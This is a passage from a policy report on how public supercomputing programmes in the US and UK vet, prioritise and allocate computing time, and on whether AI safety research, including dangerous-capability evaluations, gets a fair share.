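OLCF also forbids users to store or handle information about the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The project's lead is responsible for knowing whether the project generates such information. But evaluators test a model to find out what it will produce, so they can't know in advance whether it will generate any of this information.

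OLCF considers exemptions, and a council reviews special requests every week. OLCF's examples are longer running times, reserved machines and extra storage, so an evaluator's request to run a cyber test would be unusual.

Foreign evaluators may face an additional delay. According to Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects*, the Energy Department's order counts some information about computer vulnerabilities as sensitive, and non-citizens must pass a review before starting work that involves it. If a cyber evaluation fell into this category, a foreign researcher could wait weeks for permission that a colleague studying honesty in chatbots would not need.

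UK Biobank's oversight committee warned that someone might be able to prompt an AI model trained on participants' records into reproducing them. The obvious way to measure this risk is to train a model and try to extract the records, but a data thief would do the same, so a researcher's purpose may be in doubt. The committee proposed that UK Biobank and similar custodians jointly commission outside research on re-identification. Commissioning the work removes that doubt, but it makes the research less independent because the custodians choose the questions.

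Reviewers' incentives favour refusing safety research, because a reviewer who approves a project that goes wrong will probably be blamed, while few people will notice a useful project that never ran. Some researchers may not apply, or may describe their work too vaguely for a reviewer to assess. None of this proves that computing centres often refuse safety research, and a well-informed reviewer might approve most of it.

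Technical monitoring is not yet a good substitute for reading the proposal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) describes identifying what kind of job is running on a machine as an open problem. It also notes that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure. An operator can inspect users' files, as OLCF reserves the right to do, but files from an evaluation may look much like those from a real attack.

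### Ways to admit hazardous research

One option is to give these proposals to specialist reviewers. The Energy Department's order already provides for expert reviews, but its definition of an expert covers security, export control, technology transfer, counterintelligence and intelligence. Someone who had run AI evaluations could tell whether a test needed dangerous material or would work as well with a harmless substitute. UK Biobank, where ethicists see the applications and committees take the hard cases, would be a reasonable model. Reviewers would be hard to find, because few people know the field well and some of them work for the companies whose models the applicants want to test.

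Tiered clearance would match the checks to the hazard. Most alignment research on open-weight models could go ahead without misuse review. Tests that use harmless stand-ins could get a short review, and only projects likely to generate dangerous material would go through the full procedure. The Energy Department already varies its checks by country and subject. At Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia, the vetting period for most foreign nationals is only seven days, according to Young's *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign National*.

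Tiered checks delay applicants in the highest tier. NAIRR Pilot (2025) promises a quick review for its three-month start-up awards, but an applicant who needed an indices check could then wait another 45 days, half the length of the award. This delay matters more in AI than in most sciences because the developer may replace the model before the test begins.

Isolated machines are the most secure option and probably the most expensive. Existing protected environments are only partly suitable, because they are built to keep outsiders away from data, while a cyber evaluation must also stop the model's actions from affecting anyone else. CITADEL runs on machines that other projects use at the same time, and OLCF's *Sensitive Data Rules* warn that foreign nationals may be on the system while a sensitive job is running. Universities are building protected environments too, including one for controlled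 health data that opened in June on a shared cluster in San Diego (Bruch, 2026). For the riskiest tests, a centre would probably have to set aside separate hardware, which might stand idle between projects.

Isolation also limits which models researchers can test. An open-weight model would run on a machine with no outside connection, but the developer of a frontier model would have to install it there or handle containment itself.

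Protected environments may also exclude more foreign researchers than ordinary ones do. If a centre applied its rules for export-controlled data to evaluations of dangerous AI abilities, some members of a university team could work on the team's other experiments but not on these evaluations. The team would then have to redesign the project around its members' citizenship or run the evaluations on rented commercial machines, where the public programme could not control how the team contained them.

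## Who sets the priorities and where safety research ranks

An eligible researcher who passes the security checks can still be turned down because the programme prioritises other subjects. Several groups shape those priorities. Legislators and finance ministries decide how much public computing there is and broadly what it is for. A ministry or agency turns this into a strategy, officials write calls for proposals based on it, and reviewers apply each call's criteria. Officials or the director of a computing centre may then have some computing hours left to allocate at their discretion.

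The US Congress has not written NAIRR's purposes into law, so the agencies and the White House can change them. The partners who lend machines also have a say over who uses those machines.

In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government committed up to £750 million to a new supercomputer in Edinburgh for science in general, besides the extra £1 billion for AIRR. It also criticised earlier programmes for putting machine usage ahead of results. For AIRR, it promised to back national priorities, to prefer "big bets over small wins", and to admit everyone without spreading capacity thinly. These principles suit large projects with visible scientific or economic benefits. The benefit of safety research is often that it prevents harm, which is harder to show in an application.

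In AIRR's 2026 call for large projects, a joint team from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the responsible ministry, made the final decisions after expert review. The team could also pause a project to make room for urgent national needs, according to *AI open access call*. At the US Department of Energy's computing centres, directors can award some computing time outside the main competitions. A safety researcher who needed to test a new model quickly might do better applying to a director than waiting for an annual call.

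### How NAIRR's goals changed

The NAIRR pilot's first call for proposals, in January 2024, gave priority to safety. NSF and the Department of Energy invited proposals on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" (Dillon, 2024, *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*), a phrase from the title of President Biden's executive order on AI. NSF said it would consider other subjects second, including healthcare, the environment, infrastructure and AI education. The call closed on 1 March, after about five weeks, and a general call followed in May.

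Bruch lists four goals that NAIRR had by September 2026: to speed up AI and the science that uses it, to train a workforce, to increase the use of public and private resources, and to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust". The last goal still covers a good deal of safety research. It suits research on the inner workings of models better than the 2024 theme did. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities would have to argue that their work counts as security or trust, which should not be difficult. The larger change is in rank, since other subjects had to wait behind safety in 2024, whereas safety now shares a list with three broader goals and has no stated preference or amount of time.

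NAIRR has also moved closer to the Genesis Mission, the White House initiative to accelerate scientific discovery with AI. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the new NAIRR Operations Center, told Bruch that the centre is specifically aligned with the mission, and described the programme's focus as research that leads to start-ups, products and discoveries. This doesn't exclude safety research, but when requests exceed supply, an applicant working on fusion or new materials can more easily show a connection to the Genesis Mission than one studying deception in language models.

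### How AIRR's calls left safety out

AIRR's calls for large projects became narrower over a year. The first, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was open for a week to universities and public research organisations. Its subjects included basic AI research, especially on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). In November 2025 UKRI published what it called the first "mission-driven" call, for projects of 200,000 to 1 million GPU hours. Open Access followed in June 2026 with almost the same list of subjects.

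| Call | Open | Subjects named | Nearest opening for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch call | 30 June to 7 July 2025 | Basic AI research (especially embodied AI), biosciences, materials discovery, defence and national security | Basic AI research, or national security |
| AI for Science | 21 November to 21 December 2025 | Materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies, AI-driven discovery | New models for automated discovery |
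| Open Access | 4 June to 17 July 2026 | The same five sciences, and AI for scientific discovery | New algorithms and tools for scientific discovery |

None of the three lists mentions safety, alignment or evaluation, but the first gave researchers in these areas more ways to apply. An alignment group could reasonably have described its work as basic AI research, and a group testing whether models help with cyberattacks could have applied under national security, but neither option remained by November.

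The wording matters because officials apply it before any expert does. In the 2026 call, UKRI checked whether each proposal was within its remit and sent only those that passed to reviewers. Officials could therefore reject an excellent proposal on deceptive chatbots before any expert had read it. The reviewers' first criterion was also alignment with the priority subjects.

A determined applicant could have rewritten the proposal to fit under AI for scientific discovery, where the list of topics was open-ended and included new algorithms and early AI products. A study of whether an AI system that designs experiments reports their results honestly would probably have qualified. It might use the same method and number of GPU hours as the chatbot study, but its findings would concern laboratory assistants instead of the systems that most people use. Researchers who adapt in this way get computing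 time but work on a somewhat different question.

AIRR's small routes have no such restriction. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* applies the science themes only to Open Access, so a safety researcher can still use Gateway. A safety project's subject therefore limits how large an award it can get on AIRR more than whether it can get one. The largest Open Access award was 140 times the largest Gateway award.

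The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* underlies the calls and describes AI-enabled science as a source of national influence and economic growth. One of its examples is Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that grew out of DeepMind. The government also wants Sovereign AI to prioritise these fields when it supports companies, so the strategy affects both the academic calls and much of the time set aside for start-ups.

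### Time set aside for two government bodies

Safety research has guaranteed capacity on AIRR, but that capacity belongs to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In 2023 UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* announced priority access for the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* repeated the promise for the institute under its original name. In the 2025 roadmap, ministers went further and guaranteed dedicated capacity for both AISI and Sovereign AI. AISI can use its share to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and analyse risks from the most advanced systems. Each body decides how to distribute its own capacity.

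It is unclear how much computing time the AI Security Institute (AISI) gets. It advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in AIRR and Britain's programme for a larger, "exascale" supercomputer, but that figure describes the machines and gives little indication of how many hours AISI can use. The roadmap gives no percentage for either body, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, said at the time that more detail was needed.

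Sovereign AI's awards are for up to 1 million GPU hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The UK government named six companies in a press release and reported that the fund was discussing AIRR access with around 30 firms. If all 30 received the maximum in the same year, they would need 30 million GPU hours, or 63% of what Isambard-AI could supply with every chip running all year. Many will get less or nothing, so the total will probably be far lower.

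The Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* values the start-ups' access at about £20 million a year. At an assumed price of £2 per GPU hour, that would be 10 million hours, which is about a fifth of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity and more than the 8 million hours offered in the whole Open Access call.

These awards have begun to affect other users. Salmon reports that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period the government's evaluators studied, but the evaluators saw early signs that capacity was limiting demand as further allocations began, particularly through Sovereign AI.

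A start-up working on safety could get some of this time, since "trust & assurance" is one of the fund's focus areas. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page lists four criteria: relevance to British capability, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for computing. A company that sells testing services could meet them, but a non-profit that wants to publish unwelcome findings about companies' models has no path to growth in an investor's sense. The government also buys some safety work directly. One of the first challenges in Sovereign AI's procurement scheme is to help security officers judge the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

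AISI's guaranteed capacity is valuable, but it does little for researchers outside government unless AISI shares it. AISI also depends on developers for early access to their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. AISI leads the Alignment Project, a separate fund that supports alignment research by outsiders. According to the UK government, its backers include UKRI, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Company money does not make the research dependent as long as the companies do not control the questions or the publication of results.

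### The argument for reserving a share

The main argument for reserving a share of public computing for safety research is that companies will do too little of it. A company that makes its models safer gains some of the benefit, through a better reputation and fewer accidents, but the rest goes to the public and to rivals who read the results. The company therefore has less reason to pay for the work than society does, and even less reason to pay for research that might show its own product to be dangerous. Public computing adds little when it supports work companies would have done anyway, so it is most useful where private funding is scarce.

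Besides safety, Besiroglu and colleagues list other neglected work, including models for tropical diseases, climate change and languages with little written material, as well as risky research that mixes methods from different disciplines. The principle therefore supports several claims to the same machines. To put safety research first, its advocates also have to argue that the harm at stake is larger or the work more urgent.

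Figures on how much companies devote to safety research are poor. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. These figures measure things too different to show how large the shortfall is. They do show that people have been proposing fixed shares for companies for some time, and Gan tries to work out what such a share would cost.

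### A model of a company's computing

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI company during a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. The company starts with 45% of its computing going to customers, 5% to safety research and 50% to capability research, which makes models more powerful. Its total computing doubles every six months. A regulator wants to raise the safety share, and Gan asks whether the extra computing should come from customers or from capability research.

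More computing speeds up capability research, but with diminishing returns. The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing used, so halving the share of computing that goes to capability research would cut the pace at any given moment to 71% of what it would otherwise be. Because total computing keeps growing, this would lengthen the 18-month takeoff period by only 4.1 months.

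Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces later danger. The chance of a catastrophe in any month is

(h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

h is the risk of operating a model at a given level of capability for a month, and k is the risk of each step to a higher level. Both depend on how capable the AI already is. Slower progress means more months of operating risk at each level, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

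The rate of learning, compared with its starting level, is

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%).

Half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing, because the company learns something by watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. At the starting share of 5%, safety knowledge halves the monthly danger about every eight months. Tripling the share to 15% shortens that to about six months, which is a worthwhile gain but much less than a threefold one.

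Gan then sets two limits on the regulator. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in the takeoff period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. As an assumption to explore, Gan uses a 75% probability of catastrophe without any intervention, with 25% as a lower case. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

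Within these limits, devoting a constant 14.8% of computing to safety, all of it taken from customers' share, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%. Under this schedule, the company starts with more than a third of its computing on safety and returns to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. Early work helps more because the knowledge it produces protects against all the danger that follows, and because customers lose less at the start, when models are weaker and computing is scarcer. In the lower-risk case, the same approach cuts the probability from 25% to 14%.

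Whether capability research should also give up computing for safety depends on whether customers can use the computing that is freed when the takeoff period ends and the company no longer needs that research. If they can, any delay harms them a lot, and taking safety's extra share from customers does less harm. If they can't, delay does little harm and capability research should contribute. The break-even point comes when customers can use 63.5% of all computing after the takeoff period, but this figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing, it should contribute however much customers can use. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use as well as research.

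Gan acknowledges that the results depend on assumed danger functions and on modeling a single company, with its rival represented only as a deadline. The percentages are therefore much less useful than the explanation of why they change.

### What applies to public machines

The model's choice between customers and capability research does not apply to a public supercomputer, which has no paying customers. Moving its hours from fusion to safety would not noticeably delay frontier AI, but it would take computing time from other scientists, whose work has no value in the model. The catastrophe figures don't apply either, because they assume that the company's safety knowledge protects its own models. A university group's findings reduce danger only if developers use them.

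Diminishing returns probably do apply to public machines. Gan assumes that the value customers get rises with the square root of their computing, so the first hours taken from them reduce that value the least. If other sciences' use of a public machine followed the same curve, taking 5% of their hours would reduce the value they get by about 2.5%. The figure is only illustrative, but the reasoning is sound where reviewers rank proposals well, because a small reserve would displace the projects that were only just approved. A reserve of a third would also displace much better projects.

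The case for acting early also applies in part, because knowledge gained now can help with every model developers build later. Waiting until AIRR reaches its full size in 2030 would lose some of that benefit. Acting early matters more if AI progress is fast, and less if findings about today's models soon become outdated.

Gan's model also shows that moving computing from capability research to safety research can backfire if safety researchers learn nothing. The company then advances more slowly, so it spends longer at each dangerous level without being better protected. A useless safety project on a public machine would do less harm because it would not slow frontier research, but it would still use computing hours that could have gone to a better project.

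### When safety work also advances capability

Reserving a share for safety research requires defining it, and the line between safety and capability research is hard to draw. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Interpretability research can expose a model's hidden faults and also show developers how to make the model more efficient. A good test of dangerous abilities also lets developers measure progress in them.

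Gan examined how much this overlap matters to a regulator who must choose a fixed share before knowing how safety research works. Gan considered 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its results transfer to stronger models, and whether it also advances capability. In the ten where it does not advance capability, the fixed share leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than a comparable rule chosen with full knowledge. In the three where it does, the difference is much larger, reaching 5.9 points when lost services are limited to 11.5% and customers can use the freed computing.

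In the model, the fixed share goes wrong because it is too small. Safety work that also advances capability causes less delay and costs customers less, so a regulator who knew about the overlap would have chosen more of it. Gan's result is therefore a reason to find out how much safety work advances capability, and a poor argument against funding it. Knowing this would remove the 5.9-point loss, while knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

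The few hours that a university group uses on a public computer will not advance the frontier much, but the group normally publishes, and developers with thousands of times more computing can then adopt its method. A reviewer would have to compare the likely reduction in risk with the likely gain in capability, including the effects of others using the results. Reviewers can make a reasonable guess about a test of weak safeguards or a new training method, but they would be speculating about much of interpretability research.

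Public programmes have one advantage in tracking how computing is used. Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool, and its 6% estimate relied on staff labelling work as best they could. On a public machine, every hour is assigned to a named project with a written purpose, so an auditor could add up the hours given to safety and compare the proposals with the resulting papers. This would catch a project that abandoned safety after winning its award, but it would not show whether a project that kept to its purpose had helped safety more than capability.

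### Objections to a reserved share

If safety research had its own share of computing hours and less competition for them, researchers would describe ordinary work on reliability or efficiency as safety research, much as a safety group might now present its work as AI for science. A broader label would make this easier. "Trustworthy AI" can cover privacy, fairness and the accuracy of a medical model, which are all worth studying but could use up the whole share before anyone ran an alignment experiment. A narrow definition would prevent that, but it might exclude approaches that nobody had thought of when writing it.

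A reserve also weakens competition. If few good safety proposals arrive, the programme must either support poor ones or leave chips idle, and it can't save unused hours for next year. Other fields could fairly ask for their own reserves. Salmon describes a separate study in which the consultancy Technopolis looked at five years of publications and found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. The consultants expected future demand to come from many fields. A programme that gave each field a reserve would have little left for open competition.

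Both problems have partial remedies. A programme could require safety proposals to reach the same minimum standard as others and return unclaimed hours to the general pool well before they expire. It could also recruit reviewers who know the field. With these rules, a small reserve would take little computing time from other users in years when safety proposals were weak.

Political capture is harder to prevent. Whoever controls a reserved share can change its purpose, and NAIRR's first theme shows how closely a stated purpose can follow current politics. A ministry could define safety as national security and direct the computing hours to its own agencies, or favour companies it hopes will bring growth. An independent board with fixed terms and published decisions would make this harder, as would a statute.

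Britain already reserves computing capacity for particular purposes, so opponents of a safety reserve there cannot easily object to reserves in general. Ministers have guaranteed capacity to AISI and Sovereign AI, and the roadmap sets aside part of AIRR for new kinds of chip and software. They did this because they thought open competition would not serve those purposes well enough, which is also the argument for reserving capacity for independent safety research.

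A smaller reform would avoid most of the objections. UKRI could name AI safety as an eligible subject in its next large call and let it compete with the sciences on equal terms. This would need no separate budget or guaranteed awards, and applicants would gain little by disguising other work as safety research. Safety proposals might still lose to projects with clearer economic benefits. If good ones kept losing for that reason, the case for a reserve would be much stronger.

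## How computing time is divided among applicants

Many proposals that reviewers like still get no computing time. In the 2026 round of INCITE, the US Department of Energy's competition for time on its largest supercomputers, reviewers judged 88% of the 142 proposals meritorious, but only 75 won awards (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). About 50 worthwhile projects were therefore turned down because there was not enough computing time. Programmes differ in how they choose among such projects and in how long they take, and for researchers who test new AI models, the delay can matter more than the chance of winning an award.

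### From proposal to running job

INCITE has the most demanding procedure. Applicants write up to 15 pages on the scientific question, the method and why a smaller machine would not be enough. They also submit a table of milestones with the node hours each one needs.

Proposals then go through two reviews. Panels of outside scientists, 109 people in the 2026 round, judge the merit of the research, and a separate panel on data and AI can join them. In the technical review, staff at the computing centres check whether the software runs efficiently on many GPUs and whether the team has asked for a sensible amount of time. According to INCITE, potential impact counts most, and the technical review shows whether a highly ranked project is ready for the machine. A committee of centre directors and senior staff then makes the awards, subject to the department's approval. When a machine is oversubscribed,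 the committee estimates how much time each project could give up and uses the milestones to decide what to cut. Applicants can appeal against procedural mistakes but not against the reviewers' scientific judgement.

The technical check could be a problem for safety researchers, because an evaluation often consists of thousands of separate test conversations, which can run on separate GPUs at different times. Berrill and colleagues warn that loosely connected jobs probably don't qualify if a smaller machine could finish them in a reasonable time. INCITE also steers most requests for less than 20% of the average award towards other programmes. On Oak Ridge's Frontier machine, that threshold is about 660,000 GPU hours, nearly half the largest award in AIRR's Open Access call.

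A team that wins an INCITE award can't use it until every institution on the project has signed a user agreement, and INCITE warns that delays in signing can put the award at risk. *After the Award* (2026) calls this kind of problem an "authorization gap". A programme may count a credit award as access even if the team never activates it or can't use the account with the data it needs, so the paper recommends measuring activation, continued use and research output as well as awards.

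Once the work begins, the project lead sends INCITE a report every quarter. Awards can last up to three years, subject to an annual review of whether the team has met its milestones. In the 2026 round, 19 of 20 renewals (95%) succeeded, compared with 46% of new proposals.

### Four ways to divide the hours

| Route | What applicants write | Who decides | Deadline to earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
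| INCITE | 15 pages and supporting documents | Expert panels, centre staff and a committee | 15 June 2026 to 1 February 2027 (33 weeks) |
| ACCESS, two smallest tiers | An abstract or one page | Machine operators | No deadline; usually approved within a day |
| ACCESS, largest tier | 10 pages and supporting documents | Expert panel and machine operators | 31 July to 1 October 2026 (9 weeks) |
| AIRR Open Access | Application form | Fellow applicants, then officials | 17 July to 24 August 2026 (5 weeks) |
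| Director's discretionary time | Request to the centre | Centre director | No deadline |

Large annual competitions such as INCITE suit long projects whose questions will still matter in a year or two. The median award on Frontier in 2026 was 700,000 node hours, or 2.8 million GPU hours at four GPUs per node, which is twice the maximum in Open Access. The review takes four months, according to INCITE (2026), and most of the remaining wait is between the announcement in November and the start of access in February.

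INCITE also offers a precedent for reserving a share of computing for safety research, because it sets aside 10% of its hours for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. In 2026, reviewers rated 33 of the 37 early-career proposals (89%) as having high or middling merit, about the same share as for proposals overall. That year's results counter the objection that a reserve attracts weak proposals, but the share was only 61% in 2024, so quality can vary a good deal from year to year. Only 13 of the 37 proposals in 2026 succeeded, so the reserve did not make winning easy.

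ACCESS reviews larger requests more closely. Jetstream2, one of the programme's machines, lists ceilings of 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits for the three lower tiers. The first tier requires only an abstract and the second a one-page description, and the machines' operators check both for suitability. The third requires a three-page proposal, which experts review. ACCESS approves most requests in under 24 hours, according to NJEdge (2026). A team can start small, learn how much time its experiments use, and then move up a tier.

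ACCESS reviews applications for Maximize, its largest tier, twice a year. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* says that if a grant with its own merit review already supports the work, the panel will not review the science again and will judge only the method, the plan and the efficient use of the machine. A safety group funded by a private donor may have no such grant, so the panel would review its science too. Reviewers can also reject a proposal that lacks performance data or does not describe the team's other computing resources.

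Approved projects in this tier have tended to get most of what they requested. In one round in 2024, 90 projects received an average of 90% of their requests, including more than 4 million GPU hours in total, and ACCESS (2024) reported room for more. The 90% average excludes rejected proposals and may be out of date for GPUs, because by June 2026 AI-related project activity on ACCESS had risen by 900% since the programme began in 2022.

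A fixed-size call, such as Open Access, has a published budget and a single deadline. Judging all applications together makes the comparison fair, but a good proposal that misses the deadline gets no time from that call. AIRR's two small routes have no deadline, and Isambard describes their assessment as prompt without giving a number of days. EuroHPC also divides its time through separate calls. According to *FAIR-Compute*, a study of how British facilities allocate computing time (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), EuroHPC has built a platform that gives researchers one login and one allocation system across its machines. This should reduce paperwork for users who move between machines, but it doesn't increase the computing time available.

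Discretionary time is the most flexible way to allocate computing time. The directors of the Energy Department's two leadership computing centres control 10% of the time on their machines. INCITE gets up to 60%, and a programme tied more closely to the department's mission gets 30%. Directors accept requests all year and award up to thousands of node hours. An award of 5,000 node hours on Frontier would be 20,000 GPU hours, as much as AIRR's Rapid Access route offers. ALCF says its discretionary awards are for exploratory work, education and preparation for larger proposals. A first test of a new model could count as exploratory, but the applicant would depend on one director's interest in the subject.

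### AIRR's three tiers and its lottery

UKRI asked the applicants to Open Access to review one another's proposals. Each received up to five proposals and had three to four weeks to rate them from one to five stars, with written comments. According to UKRI's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, anyone who missed the deadline would have their own proposal rejected automatically, and reviewers could not use generative AI.

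The method, called distributed peer review, spares UKRI from recruiting outside experts and convening panels, which probably avoids considerable work. British operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that allocation reviews take around 60 to 100 person-hours, and the researchers concluded that review limits these programmes' growth more than hardware does. Distributed review can also handle far more proposals than a typical computing call receives. The ALMA radio telescope used it for 1,497 proposals in one cycle (*Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, 2022).

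Reviewers who are also competitors have a reason to mark others down. UKRI therefore divides applicants into pools and has each person review proposals from a pool other than their own, so a harsh score can't improve the reviewer's own position. For an earlier AIRR call, UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025) also said that applicants from the same institution would not receive each other's proposals.

These safeguards don't ensure that reviewers know the applicant's field. Applicants review each other's proposals, and in Open Access most of them were probably working on materials, fusion, medicine or the other named sciences. An alignment group that fitted its proposal to the call could easily have had five reviewers who had never run an alignment experiment.

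After the reviews, UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. Top-tier proposals get priority, and UKRI can choose among them partly at random if there are too many for the available hours. It may then choose middle-tier proposals partly at random until the hours run out. UKRI emphasises that only proposals above a quality threshold can enter the draw.

The number of winners depends on how much time they request. The 2026 call offered 8 million GPU hours, enough for five projects at the 1.4 million maximum or 160 at the 50,000 minimum. That is about a sixth of the 47.7 million GPU hours Isambard-AI could supply in a year if it ran continuously.

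In a hypothetical round, 60 teams each ask for 300,000 hours, 18 million in all, but only 8 million are available. Reviewers place ten proposals in the top tier, 30 in the middle and 20 at the bottom. The top ten use 3 million hours. The remaining 5 million are enough for 16 of the 30 middle proposals, which could be chosen by a draw that gives each a 53% chance.

The real odds would also depend on the pool, because *AI open access call* gives each pool its own budget. Suppose two pools each have 4 million hours and 15 middle proposals, but the first has eight top proposals and the second has two. After its top proposals are funded, the first pool has 1.6 million hours left, enough for five middle proposals. The second has 3.4 million left, enough for 11. A middle proposal would then have a 33% chance in the first pool and a 73% chance in the second. Larger pools would reduce this difference,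 since the best proposals would be spread more evenly.

### Whether a lottery is a good idea

Supporters of lotteries argue that reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but can't reliably rank the good ones. Simple arithmetic supports this for small panels. Suppose a proposal has five reviewers whose ratings typically differ from its true quality by about one star (a standard deviation of one). If two proposals truly differ by 0.3 stars, their average scores will put them in the wrong order nearly a third of the time. A lottery makes the role of chance explicit instead of presenting that order as a judgement of merit. It may also help proposals on unfamiliar subjects or from little-known applicants, which reviewers might otherwise place just below the cutoff.

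The best argument against the lottery is that a draw across a wide middle tier would throw away useful information. By the same arithmetic, five reviewers will put two proposals that differ by a full star in the right order about 94% of the time. The lottery's quality therefore depends largely on how narrow UKRI keeps the middle tier.

Request size is another difficulty, because a project at the maximum uses as many hours as 28 at the minimum. If every middle proposal has the same chance regardless of size, applicants have little reason to ask for less. Reviewers can object to an inflated request, but each reviewer reads only five proposals and can't easily weigh one large project against 28 small ones.

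Losing a draw also matters less when applicants can enter another. A team that narrowly misses out in ACCESS's largest tier can apply again within six months. But a British university group that lost in July 2026 had no later call of that size to enter, so chance may have decided whether its project happened at all.

There is little evidence on how lotteries work in practice. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UKRI, has used partial randomisation in a grant scheme since 2023. NERC (2025) analysed the scheme and found a small effect that was often not statistically significant. This suggests that lotteries warrant neither great hopes nor great fears, although grants differ from computing time and the scheme is still young.

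A lottery limited to near-ties seems reasonable for AIRR. For safety researchers, it matters less than the choice of reviewers and the list of eligible subjects, because it can't help a proposal that officials have already excluded or that reviewers didn't understand.

### Queues and quotas

An award of computing time is permission to join a queue. Scheduling software ranks the waiting jobs by a weighted sum:

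priority = (a × waiting time) + (b × fair share) + (c × service level) + (d × job size) + …

The fair-share term in a job's priority falls as the user's recent consumption rises, which stops one group from dominating the machine. The operator chooses how much weight each term gets, so these technical settings also decide whose jobs run first. The software can run small jobs in the gaps between large ones if this won't delay jobs ahead of them in the queue.

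Users must state a maximum running time for each job, and the machine stops any job that exceeds it. Most users therefore ask for more time than they need. This protects their work but makes their jobs harder to schedule, so they may start later.

Zachariadis and colleagues simulated different rules for ordering jobs, using records from an American university machine. On a crowded artificial workload, jobs waited an average of 113 minutes when the machine took them in order of arrival and about 82 minutes under better priority rules. On the real records, where the machine was only about a quarter full, the choice of rule made almost no difference. In separate tests of priority weights under heavier load, average waits ranged from about 6 to 18 hours, which is still short compared with weeks or months of review.

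Isambard-AI is busy enough that the rules for dividing its time matter. It runs at more than 90% of capacity, and its operators keep a small buffer to prevent long queues (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*).

Quotas control how fast a project uses its allocation. Without them, many teams would leave their work until the last month and find the machine full. UKRI applied quotas to Open Access projects for their full duration. DiRAC, a British computing service for physics and astronomy, cancels unused credits every quarter. It also reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%.

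In AIRR's 2025–26 Innovator call, teams that had not already used a Gateway award spent their first month on trial, and UKRI released the rest of their hours only if the work proved feasible. This is a sensible alternative to requiring performance data from newcomers, who may not have had a machine to collect it on.

Most facilities deduct time from a project's allocation for all the GPUs a job reserves, even if they are idle. This puts researchers who work interactively at a disadvantage. Someone studying a model's internal calculations might load it onto eight GPUs, run a short test and spend 20 minutes thinking about the result. The model has to stay in memory all that time, so the project uses up its hours on eight GPUs that are mostly idle. Preparing a batch of tests in advance uses fewer hours, but it is poorly suited to exploratory research.

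### How scarce the hours are

Applicants requested 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computing time as INCITE could award in 2026, depending on the machine. In Canada, GPUs are much scarcer than ordinary processors. In its 2025 competition, which attracted 702 projects, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) awarded on average 84% of the general computing that researchers requested but only 31% of the GPU time. Safety researchers almost always need GPUs, so they should expect to receive a share closer to 31%. Applicants may ask for more than they need because they expect cuts, so the true shortage is probably somewhat smaller.

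In Britain, some applicants have asked for ten times the available computing time, according to Olson. Charging a fee would reduce such requests, but the director of the centre that runs Isambard-AI told her that it would also displace some socially valuable projects. Fees would probably displace safety research too, because non-profits and university groups could rarely outbid companies.

The British government has also commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to forecast demand for AI computing. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimates current British demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100s, and expects it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. National programmes supposedly meet about 15% of current demand.

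These numbers are hard to reconcile with existing machines. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, more than 100 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The percentage may describe the share of users or projects rather than hours. The estimate of current demand also looks too high, because meeting it would take about 4 million H100s running all year, around a fifth of the world capacity that Epoch AI counted in May 2026. Technopolis relied partly on a survey, which it acknowledged probably over-represented users of national facilities.

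Technopolis forecasts that demand will grow about thirtyfold by 2031, more than AIRR's planned twentyfold expansion. The direction of this forecast is more believable than its size. But many potential users get no time on AIRR now, so even if demand grew only half as fast, AIRR would still have to ration its hours. The rules for dividing computing time will still matter after the new machines arrive.

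### Whether evaluators can wait

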